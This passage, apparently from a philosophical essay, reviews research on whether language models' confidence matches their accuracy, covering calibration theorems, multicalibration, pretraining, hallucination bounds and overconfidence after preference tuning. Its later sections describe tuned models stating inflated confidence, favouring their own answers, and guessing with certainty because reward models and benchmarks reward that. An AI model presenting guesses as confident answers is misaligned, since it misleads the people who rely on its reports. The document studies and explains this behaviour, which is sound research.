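The second step is valid only because the game is finite and the players can randomise. The same kind of inference fails in general. As Hart remarks, every child has a mother, but it does not follow that there is a mother of all children. According to Hart, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear.

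Hart also shows that *N*³ days are enough for the forecaster to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/*N*. That is 1,000 days for an error of 10 percentage points and a million days for an error of 1 point.

This is a harder case for Dunn's account of reliability than Goldman's uniform credence of 0.7. The randomising forecaster would stay calibrated in nearby situations, because the strategy works for any weather. Given enough days, the strategy is about as reliable by Dunn's measure as a process can be, yet it involves no knowledge of the weather.

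We could accept that this forecaster is competent at matching its numbers to frequencies, since it does so reliably. But that competence doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella, and the same competence in a language model wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Matching frequencies can therefore be at most part of the aim of confidence.

The theorem requires the forecaster to see the outcome after each forecast, because the strategy depends on the record so far. A language model with fixed weights gets feedback during training but none while it answers 1,000 separate benchmark questions, so it can't correct its confidence as it goes. If its confidence matches its accuracy on new questions, the information needed for this must already be in its weights or in the prompt.

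But a company could add software that records outcomes and adjusts the model's confidence. Foster and Hart describe a simple method that replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, the corrected forecast is 40%. They prove that in the long run, for any sequence of weather, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration term. A deployed system might therefore be calibrated because of this record-keeping, with the model contributing only the sorting.

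### Errors that cancel

Even a forecaster that never sees an outcome can appear calibrated if its overconfidence in one subject offsets its underconfidence in another. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 500 answers about medicine and 500 about law, and gets 450 of the medical answers and 350 of the legal ones right. Overall, 80% are right, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But the model is underconfident by 10 points in medicine and overconfident by 10 points in law, so a lawyer who relies on the 80% figure will find that 30% of the legal answers are wrong, instead of the 20% she expected.

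*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) argues that calibration on average is hard to use because people who ask a model questions tend to care about one area and want to know how often answers to questions like theirs are right.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found confidence errors that cancelled out within a single subject. They used a separate predictor to estimate the chance that each of the model Qwen3-8B's answers to computer security questions was right. Among answers given a chance between 70% and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1%, close to the 74.7% that were right. But when the reasoning the model wrote before answering considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% of its final answers were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest.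 Fewer than 100 answers fell in this range, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within many groups at once. The groups can overlap, so a question about medical regulation can count under both medicine and law. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They worried about cases like a bank that assigns everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that number is the community's average repayment rate, it is perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole but unfair to the members who are likely to repay.

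Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require a predictor to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, in every sufficiently large group from a chosen family. The family consists of groups that some limited kind of computation can pick out, such as those defined by combinations of four attributes. Requiring calibration in every possible group would amount to requiring perfect predictions, which no algorithm could learn to make from a limited sample of data.

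The usual algorithm finds a group and a confidence level where confidence poorly matches accuracy, replaces that confidence with the share of the group's answers at that level that were right, and repeats. In the example above, it would change the 80% to 90% for medicine and 70% for law. The Brier score would fall from 0.16 to 0.15, and the resolution would rise from zero to 0.01. So when accuracy differs between groups, a multicalibrated forecaster has to discriminate between them instead of repeating the base rate.

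How much this answers the objection depends on how the test groups the answers. Someone with a table of the model's average accuracy in each subject could pass a test of calibration by subject without reading any answers. To pass a test that also groups answers by how the model reasoned, the forecaster would have to pay attention to the reasoning. Fedorova and colleagues found that also grouping answers by features of the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim, lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% compared with grouping by subject alone. On all four of their benchmarks, grouping by reasoning alone also gave better calibration within subjects than correcting confidence on all the answers together, although the algorithm was not given the subjects.

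Feedback also weakens multicalibration as evidence of knowledge. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra about checks that select certain days from the record, such as every day after two dry ones. A forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can eventually pass every such check that a computer program could carry out. However, passing a test without knowledge may require a lot of computation. Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, and much commercial encryption relies on that being difficult.

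A language model with fixed weights has no such feedback, so calibration within many groups is better evidence of knowledge in a model than in Foster and Vohra's forecaster, provided the confidence measured is the model's own. Fedorova and colleagues fit their corrections to labelled answers after the model has finished, and leave the model itself unchanged. Their results show that the model's reasoning contains information about its errors, but not that the model uses this information when it states its confidence.

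### Changing the questions

A forecaster who always reports the base rate becomes miscalibrated when the mix of easy and hard questions changes. Suppose the 1,000 questions at the start of this section were half easy and half hard, and the model got 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. A new test has 200 easy questions and 800 hard ones. If the model is as accurate as before on each kind, it gets 180 + 240 = 420 right, or 42%. A forecaster who still reports 60% is 18 points too high, while one who reports 90% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones is still perfectly calibrated. Calibration can therefore survive a new mix of questions if the confidence depends on features that continue to predict success.

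Staying calibrated is much harder when those features no longer mean what they did. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured Meta's Llama 3 in many languages and found an average expected calibration error of 4.6% in English but 23.1% in the other languages. Aya, a model designed to be multilingual, was overconfident in every language, including English.

Corrections that work well on one set of questions often do worse on another. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that a preference-tuned model was overconfident on unfamiliar questions, and that temperature scaling, a simple statistical correction, removed only part of this overconfidence. In *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), separate assessor models and small classifiers that use a model's internal state improved calibration on familiar questions, but not consistently on code and factual questions. *Binary Agreement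 for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that one version of its method was well calibrated on familiar data, but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when moved from one kind of mathematics to another.

These failures weaken the argument that calibration is easy to achieve. Anyone can correct the labels for a set of questions with known outcomes, but the correction may not hold for other questions. Calibration that holds after a real change of subject or language is therefore much better evidence of competence than calibration on the data used to fit it.

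Some methods carry over fairly well. Finlay and colleagues trained models on mathematics to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. Of the methods they compared, theirs had the best ECE and Brier score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA. Fedorova and colleagues also tested their predictors on benchmarks not used to fit them. Each predictor did best on the benchmark it was fitted to, but those that used the model's reasoning transferred well. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that signs of doubt in the reasoning may mean much the same thing in different areas, whereas accuracy within a subject can vary a lot between settings.

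Even a change in how researchers ask for confidence can make a model's responses inconsistent. Ghosh and colleagues asked their models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five verbal labels, and for a choice between answering and passing. The pairwise correlations between these measures were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, far below the minimum of 0.60 they had set in advance. When asked for a number, the models gave 90 or more in 87% of cases. Yet in about a quarter of those cases, they chose to pass when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. A model with a 90% chance of being right would gain 0.7 points on average by answering, so at least one of the two responses was a poor guide to its chances. These were small models from one family, and larger or newer ones may be more consistent.

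A failure on new questions doesn't prove that a model has no competence. Sosa ties competence to normal conditions, and an archer who misses in a gale may still be an excellent shot. Llama 3 could have a competence that covers only English questions. But the conditions can't be as narrow as one benchmark and one way of asking, or the competence would be little more than a good score on that benchmark.

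Competence in judging answers requires discrimination, calibration within groups, and enough stability to keep both when the questions change in ordinary ways. A model with fixed weights that met all three requirements could not be merely repeating an average, correcting itself from feedback or benefiting from errors that cancel. It might still rely on something like a detailed table of which kinds of question it usually gets right. But people judge their own reliability in much the same way, so it would be odd to call the table a trick if the model had built it from its own training.

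## How pretraining produces calibrated probabilities

A base model's confidence often matches its accuracy, even though nobody trains it to report how reliable it is. Whether this match could count as an ability depends partly on how it arises.

### Early tests

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested the AI company Anthropic's base models, which had 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They asked multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability the models gave each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, and calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

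Calibration was worse when a model had to write out its chosen option in full. It was much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option, because even the largest model picked it too rarely. Using "none of the above" properly requires judging whether each listed answer is right, rather than only comparing the answers with each other.

Kadavath and colleagues then had the models assess their own answers. They showed a model an answer it had given, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability the model assigned to "true" as its confidence. Without solved examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. With 20 examples, they were reasonably well calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall.

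They also trained each model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which pushed the prediction towards 67%. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. On a story-completion task the AUROC fell to 0.61, and the predictions were far too low.

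Some of what the model had learned carried over to questions with sources attached, which the researchers had never trained it on. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. This rose to 78% after the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt.

The researchers tested whether predictions like these reflect only how hard a question is for language models in general by comparing two models of the same size that had learned from different text. On the 650 trivia questions that only model A got right, A's average prediction was 46% and B's was 41%. On the 826 that only B got right, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%. So each model's predictions contained some information specific to that model. The gaps are only five to seven points, though, and most of what the models learned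 may well have been general difficulty.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the base version of GPT-4 as "highly calibrated" on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and added that post-training made its calibration worse. These results showed that calibration appears in base models, but they didn't explain why predicting text should produce it.

### Why a miscalibrated model could do better

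Nakkiran and colleagues offer what they believe is the first principled explanation of calibration on open questions. It starts from cross-entropy loss, the log score that pretraining minimises on each token. The log probabilities of the tokens add up to the log probability of the whole answer, so the loss is also a log score for whole answers. It is therefore a proper scoring rule for both tokens and whole answers.

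Their example is a model that is right only 60% of the time on questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. This model could lower its loss without learning any new facts. Suppose we multiply the probability of every wording of the model's most likely answer to each of these questions by 9/14. The total for that answer falls from 0.7 to 0.45, while the other answers still total 0.3. Dividing every probability by the new total of 0.75 makes them add up to 1 again and gives the most likely answer a probability of 60%.

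The average penalty for choosing between the most likely answer and all the others was

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696,

and it is now

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673.

Nothing else in the loss changes, because the wordings within each group keep their relative probabilities. The model therefore gains 0.023 per question from a rule that depends only on its own confidence.

A model is locally loss-optimal if no adjustment from a given family would lower its loss on a given set of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues consider the family of all adjustments that raise or lower the probability of the model's most likely answer, in all its wordings, by an amount that depends only on the model's semantic confidence. They prove that semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if the model is locally loss-optimal for this family. They also prove an approximate version,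 in which a model that is close to locally loss-optimal is close to calibrated, and vice versa.

The proof uses the slope of the loss as the adjustment begins to raise the odds of the most likely answer. This slope equals confidence minus accuracy, which is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 in the example. If the slope is positive, lowering the odds would reduce the loss, and if it is negative, raising them would. If the slope is zero at every level of confidence, the model is calibrated. Larger adjustments can't reduce the loss either, because the loss curves upwards, so a point with zero slope is its minimum.

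*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter argument of the same kind for a weaker measure of calibration. It takes all the strings whose probability under the model exceeds some threshold, and compares their share of the model's output with their share of real text. The difference between the two shares is again the slope of the loss, here as one rescales the probabilities of those strings. A model that gave every string the same probability would pass this test without knowing any language, so passing it shows only a minimal kind of calibration.

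### From the theorem to real models

The theorem does not show that any real model is locally loss-optimal. Nakkiran and colleagues need two further steps to get from pretraining to calibration, and they have only partial support for them.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict its own answers, it can easily learn the adjustments | Conjecture, with a proof that the adjustments are easy to represent |
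| Pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused | Assumption, with a proof of a weaker claim |
| A model with no improvement of this kind left is calibrated | Proof |

The assumption about pretraining is plausible because it requires only that no simple change would improve the model, which can still be far from the best possible one. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a theorem by Jarosław Błasiok and others that comes close to proving it. If small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then none of those adjustments is worth making once the loss has been minimised over slightly larger networks. However, real training may not find that minimum.

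*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising next-token loss leads to models that produce text which a test with limited computing power cannot distinguish from the training text. If such a test could detect a model's miscalibration, it could distinguish the two, so the result gives some further support to the idea that pretraining produces calibrated probabilities.

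The assumption would also explain why image classifiers, which often learn from a similar loss, are sometimes badly overconfident. Their developers care about the share of images classified correctly and often continue training after the loss on new images has started to rise. Developers of language models closely watch the loss on new text and stop training before it rises.

The remaining step is about self-prediction, and it matters most for whether calibration could be an ability. A language model can change the probability of an answer only by changing the probabilities of tokens, one at a time, and it never outputs its semantic confidence as a number. Suppose a model starts its answer about France's longest river with "The" 75% of the time and "Probably" 25% of the time. It names the Loire in 80% of the answers that start with "The" and 40% of those that start with "Probably", or 70%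 overall. To bring that total down to 60%, the model has to lower "The" to about 71%, raise "Probably" to about 29%, and then make similar changes wherever later tokens affect which river it will name.

The right changes depend on the 70%, the 80% and the 40%, so the model needs an internal estimate of what its answer will be, even before the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these estimates are available at every point in the answer, a little extra computation gives the adjusted token probabilities. The proof shows that a slightly larger model could represent the adjustment, but not that training would produce it.

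### What the experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. SimpleQA's makers picked questions that were hard for earlier OpenAI models.

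Each model saw five solved examples and answered each question 50 times. The examples led it to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on mathematics only, with chain of thought, writing out its reasoning before the answer. The researchers tested both base models and instruct models, which have been through post-training.

| Model and style of answer | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
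| Base, phrase or sentence | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, chain of thought | May be miscalibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruct, phrase or sentence | May be miscalibrated | Many overconfident |
| Instruct, chain of thought | May be miscalibrated | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Answering in a phrase or a sentence made little difference to base models' calibration. This fits the explanation, which requires a model to anticipate its answer but not the wording.

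The theory doesn't guarantee that instruct models are calibrated, because preference tuning doesn't use a proper scoring rule. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B tests the effect of preference tuning more directly. The first was the base model. The second had been through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned from example conversations using the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. The third had been through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO), a method of preference tuning. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. So a model can learn to hold a conversation without losing much calibration, at least in this family (the next section covers other tuned models). In the abstract of their 2026 conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, which is a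 broader claim than this comparison supports.

The researchers also measured how well models could predict their own answers. They took Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and gave each a small trainable add-on. For each GSM8K training problem, the add-on learned to reproduce the spread of the model's 50 final answers directly from the question, without intermediate reasoning. The training didn't use the correct answers. The better an add-on reproduced the spread on new problems, the better calibrated the original model was. Models using chain of thought and the smallest model answering in sentences did worst on both measures. This is good evidence for the explanation, but it comes from 15 combinations of model and answer style, all in one model family and on one set of problems.

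### Why reasoning makes base models underconfident

On a hard mathematics problem, a model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps, so the estimate the mechanism needs is missing when the model starts to write. Working through the steps is useful because it lets the model reach answers it could not have produced immediately. The same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately.

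This explains why calibration could fail, and the way semantic confidence works explains why the models end up with too little confidence. Suppose a model attempts a problem 50 times and answers 18 in 30 of them, while slips in the other 20 lead to various other numbers. The most common answer is 18, with a semantic confidence of 60%. On GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right, because correct attempts reach the same answer while mistakes mostly lead to different ones. Accuracy is therefore close to 100% even when confidence is 60%, so the model looks underconfident by about 40 points.

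If 18 is correct, however, 60% is the share of attempts that were right. It is much too low as a measure of trust in the majority answer, but accurate for a user who reads a single response. This kind of underconfidence is much less serious than being sure of wrong answers.

### What the match requires of a model

In base models that answered directly, calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, although they were far less accurate. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured answer probability on multiple-choice questions. Even in their results, models were not noticeably better calibrated on the tasks where they were more accurate.

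A weak model can therefore be well calibrated, much as a poor archer can know roughly how often he will miss. This makes it harder to dismiss calibration as a side effect of knowing a lot. If calibration is a competence, it is separate from competence at answering questions, and a model can be good at either without being good at the other.

The proposed mechanism also requires a model to predict its own answers to the particular question it is asked. The base-rate forecaster, who gives every answer the same 60%, does not make such predictions.

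The theorem alone does not rule out a forecaster that always reports its average accuracy. A model that had 60% confidence in every answer and was right 60% of the time would be locally loss-optimal, because the adjustments depend only on confidence and its confidence never varies. But the log score rewards discrimination as well as calibration. If the model had information that separated easy questions from hard ones, it could lower its loss by being more confident on the easy ones. Pretraining therefore pushes a model with such information away from repeating the average.

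Pretraining may also prevent some errors that cancel out when subjects are combined, such as overconfidence in one and underconfidence in another. Nakkiran and colleagues extend their argument to several sets of questions. They argue that a model should be calibrated on each set if it can predict its own answers and tell which set a question comes from. Trivia and school mathematics are easy to tell apart, and the researchers found single models that were calibrated on several sets. The argument applies less strongly within a subject, where groups of questions with opposite errors may be harder to recognise.

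The argument is that self-prediction leads to calibration, and the experiment with the add-ons found only that the two occur together, so neither shows that self-prediction is necessary for calibration. Self-prediction also differs from judging that an answer is right. A model might predict that it will name the Loire in 70% of its responses, and this figure matches its chance of being right because training aligned the two. The feedback for that alignment came from the training text, so the model has no separate way to check whether the 70% is still correct.

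A model's confidence may also depend on how a question is worded, not only on what it means. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, point out that models can give very different spreads of answers to "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and to a paraphrase of it. Pooling the answers to several paraphrases gave better estimates of uncertainty on two sets of trivia-style questions. They call this an improvement in calibration, but they measure it by AUROC, which measures discrimination.

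Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem is compatible with this sensitivity to wording. A model could be 80% confident in an answer under one wording of a question and 60% under another, and still be calibrated over a large set of questions. By Dunn's standard, though, rewordings count as nearby cases, and we would expect a competent judge to give much the same confidence each time.

### Why a calibrated model produces falsehoods

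In the theorem, an answer is "right" if it matches the answer in the data, and pretraining data is whatever people have written. Nakkiran and colleagues accept that their theory might fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where typical text differs from the truth. Kadavath and colleagues' largest models were well calibrated on it, but they could see the correct answer among the options. The section on aptness covers whether a system that predicts text can aim at truth at all. But even if everything in the training text were true, a calibrated model would still produce falsehoods.

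*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves the claim in its title for arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule, such as who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. For simplicity, Kalai and Vempala assume that every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, and that the language model writes without a prompt. They call a model calibrated if the statements it produces with any given probability make up the same share of its output as of real text. This definition compares the model's probabilities with how often people write something, which is different from matching its confidence to how often its answers are correct.

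Suppose that half of the lunch posts in the training text report a lunch that appears only once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated that the chance of the next item being new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen once. About half of all further lunch posts would therefore report lunches missing from the training text, and a calibrated model must give about half of its probability to such lunches. But the training text gives no way to distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous lunches that never happened. Nearly all of that probability goes to false statements, so about half of the lunch posts the model writes will be false.

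In its simplest form, the bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets of *n* documents:

rate of falsehoods ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true statements / number of false ones) − 7/√*n*.

With a million documents, the last term is only 0.007, and the second-to-last term is tiny for lunches. The bound also requires the unseen statements to be about equally likely to be true, on average. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without this assumption, one version of the bound becomes empty once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

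The formula gives no useful result for birthdays. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term subtracts 300/364, or 82 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues later proved a stronger version, which subtracts only 2/364 here and also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

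Neither version implies that every kind of falsehood is inevitable. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, and the titles of books and articles tend to appear many times in the training text. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for pretrained models to invent references, so invented references must have another cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

A model can also be well calibrated and still produce these falsehoods. If it doesn't know someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over the year, it will name a wrong date almost every time. But if we sampled 50 answers, few would agree, and semantic confidence in the most common date would be only a few per cent. The model's output distribution shows that it is guessing, but a user who sees only one confident-sounding date cannot tell.

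A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration in Kalai and Vempala's sense. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never state a falsehood, but it would predict text very poorly. Developers who want fewer falsehoods than the bound allows therefore have to move the model away from its pretrained probabilities, which they do in post-training.

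## How preference tuning makes models overconfident

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Preference tuning comes next and uses comparisons in which people read two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

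A small example shows why RLHF can damage calibration. Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 1 and a rival answer 0.6. If the language model gives the first answer with probability *q* and the rival otherwise, its average reward is

*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) = 0.6 + 0.4*q*.

The expected reward is highest when *q*, the probability the model gives the first answer, is 1, even if that answer has only a 70% chance of being right. The expected log score used in pretraining would be highest when *q* is 0.7. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

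OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* contains the best-known early evidence, a pair of plots showing that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training on the same MMLU questions. OpenAI grouped the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to options A, B, C and D, and plotted each group against the share of its options that were right. The plots cover only GPT-4 and do not separate the stages of post-training.

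### Six models before and after

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six open models, again using MMLU and answer probability. People normally use a tuned model through a chat template, which marks where each user message and assistant reply begins. The researchers tested each tuned model with and without the template to see how much of the overconfidence came from the format.

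| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. The chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. The average Brier score, where lower is better, rose from 0.153 to 0.217 with tuning alone. So the tuned models gave worse probabilities overall, even though they answered more questions correctly.

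The effect varied widely around the averages. Tuning alone added about 2 points of ECE to the larger Llama model and 32 to the smaller Gemma model. In all three families, ECE rose more in the smaller model, though three families are too few to establish a rule.

### More confidence in their own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then showed each tuned model a question with one of its four options as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the assistant's reply, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a choice among seven labels from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers.

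The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 15.8 points for the probability of "true", 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for labels. The researchers call this ownership bias. It also made calibration worse:

| Confidence measure | ECE, base model | ECE, tuned, model's own answer | ECE, tuned, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
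| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Label | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

This suggests a remedy that needs no retraining. Once a model has answered, we can put its answer into a user's message and ask about it there. With labels, this gave a lower ECE than the base models had.

Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, should make a model more confident in the user's answer, which is the opposite of what the researchers found. They suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it must have been confident in that answer.

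That assumption is partly reasonable. With the chat template, the smaller Llama model picked the right option 69% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model's choice of an answer is evidence that the answer is right. But the researchers attributed all four options to the model in turn, including many it would never have chosen. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, because exactly one is right. Depending on the measure, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

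The bias also appeared on grade-school mathematics, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options, where it raised ECE by an average of 6 to 18 points. The larger Qwen and Gemma models showed almost none of this bias on the mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed it on MMLU, where its ECE was 8 to 11 points higher for answers presented as its own.

Ownership bias is a problem for the claim that a tuned model's confidence is a competence. By Dunn's standard, the two versions are nearby cases, because moving an answer from one message to another changes the surroundings but not the process. The model's confidence depended on the message's label, even though the label carried no information about which option was right.

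### Reward models that favour high confidence

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the overconfidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) investigated whether reward models contribute to it. They first compared two preference-tuned models with the supervised versions they came from, asking each to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. The supervised versions' ratings varied, while the preference-tuned models' ratings were mostly high.

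They then took pairs of responses from a standard test of reward models, in which one response is better than the other, and added a confidence score to each. The reward models consistently rated the same response higher with a random score from 7 to 10 than with a random score from 0 to 3, whether it was the better or the worse of its pair. When the better response had the low score and the worse one had the high score, the reward models rated the worse response higher much more often than they had without the scores.

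Leng and colleagues found better evidence that this bias affects language models by tuning Llama 3 8B twice with PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF. In the second run, they kept the same reward model but added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. If the reward model favours high scores, this run should teach the language model to give them. ECE was higher than after ordinary PPO in nine of 12 comparisons. On direct answers to the common-sense questions, ECE rose from 17.3 to 22.2 points and AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.51, which means the model's confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

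DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, traces the bias to the people who compare responses. In DeVilling's view, raters prefer fluent, complete answers to ones that admit uncertainty, so RLHF rewards the appearance of reliability regardless of whether the answers are true. DeVilling presents no new measurements, and the claim that truth makes no difference is too strong. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA but far better after RLHF, so raters' choices must carry some information about what is true.

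DeVilling also argues, more convincingly, that a model's probabilities can be perfectly calibrated while every sentence it writes sounds certain, as with the guessed birthday in the previous section.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model on extra comparisons, in which a high confidence score should win when it is attached to a good response and lose when it is attached to a bad one. The other keeps the reward model but removes the confidence score before scoring the response, and then adjusts the reward:

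adjusted reward = *r* + 2(*r* − *a*)(*s* − 0.5),

where *r* is the reward for the response alone, *a* is a running average of recent rewards, and *s* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose the average is 1. A response that earns 2 gets 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. A response that earns 0 gets −0.8 with 90% confidence and 0.8 with 10%. High confidence now pays only when the response is better than usual.

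On direct answers to the common-sense questions, ECE was 4.6 points with this adjustment and 17.3 with ordinary PPO. AUROC was 0.58 with both. In Foster and Hart's terms, the adjustment improved the labels on the model's answers but not how well it sorted them.

The adjusted reward is also an improper scoring rule. It is linear in *s*, like the improper penalty in the first section, so a model that fully maximised it would always state 0% or 100%. The reward also compares the response with other responses by the reward model's standards, which are only partly about correctness. The remedy therefore counters the bias towards high confidence but gives the model no incentive to report its actual chance of being right.

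### Preference collapse

GPT-4's plots and the first comparison of the six open models concern the probability a model assigns to its answers, so stated confidence cannot be the whole explanation. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute overconfidence in these probabilities to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model that reflected their preferences would split its probability between the two 70 to 30. Preference tuning tends to push the preferred response's share far above 70%. Xiao and colleagues argue that the same effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is right.

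This concentration can be extreme. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o, had a confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% and 22.7% of MMLU questions, respectively. A statistical correction based only on confidence can replace the 1.0 with a more realistic number, but it has to give all of those answers the same number.

To reduce overconfidence, Xiao and colleagues gave four preference-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters further supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the right letter as the target. ECE on new questions from the same sources fell from 14.2–20.1 points to 2.4–6.5 points. Accuracy rose slightly, and the models' responses remained about as popular as before in three kinds of test.

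The loss in this training is the log score of the right letter. Unlike preference tuning, it penalises a model heavily for putting nearly all its probability on a wrong answer. The remedy's success therefore fits the idea that the damage to calibration comes from replacing a proper scoring rule with an objective that isn't one. But it doesn't show that preference collapse caused the damage, because training on right answers would reduce most kinds of overconfidence.

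The benefit mostly carried over to science questions from a source the researchers had not trained on, where the remedy lowered ECE from 8.5–13.3 points to 2.3–6.9. Temperature scaling did slightly better than the remedy for two of the models and much worse for the other two.

More intensive training, in which the model also learned to predict the text of the questions, raised the accuracy of the Llama-based model from 62% to 83%. Its ECE was 9.0 points, compared with 2.4 after the lighter training, even though the researchers had added a term to the loss that penalised miscalibration. They suggest that beyond some level of accuracy a model has to give up some calibration to improve further. When they trained on the calibration term alone, the model drifted towards random guessing. Like the base-rate forecaster, it had almost no calibration error, but its accuracy was 25%.

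### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks that developers try to do well on. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average, so guessing is better than admitting ignorance, however small *p* is.

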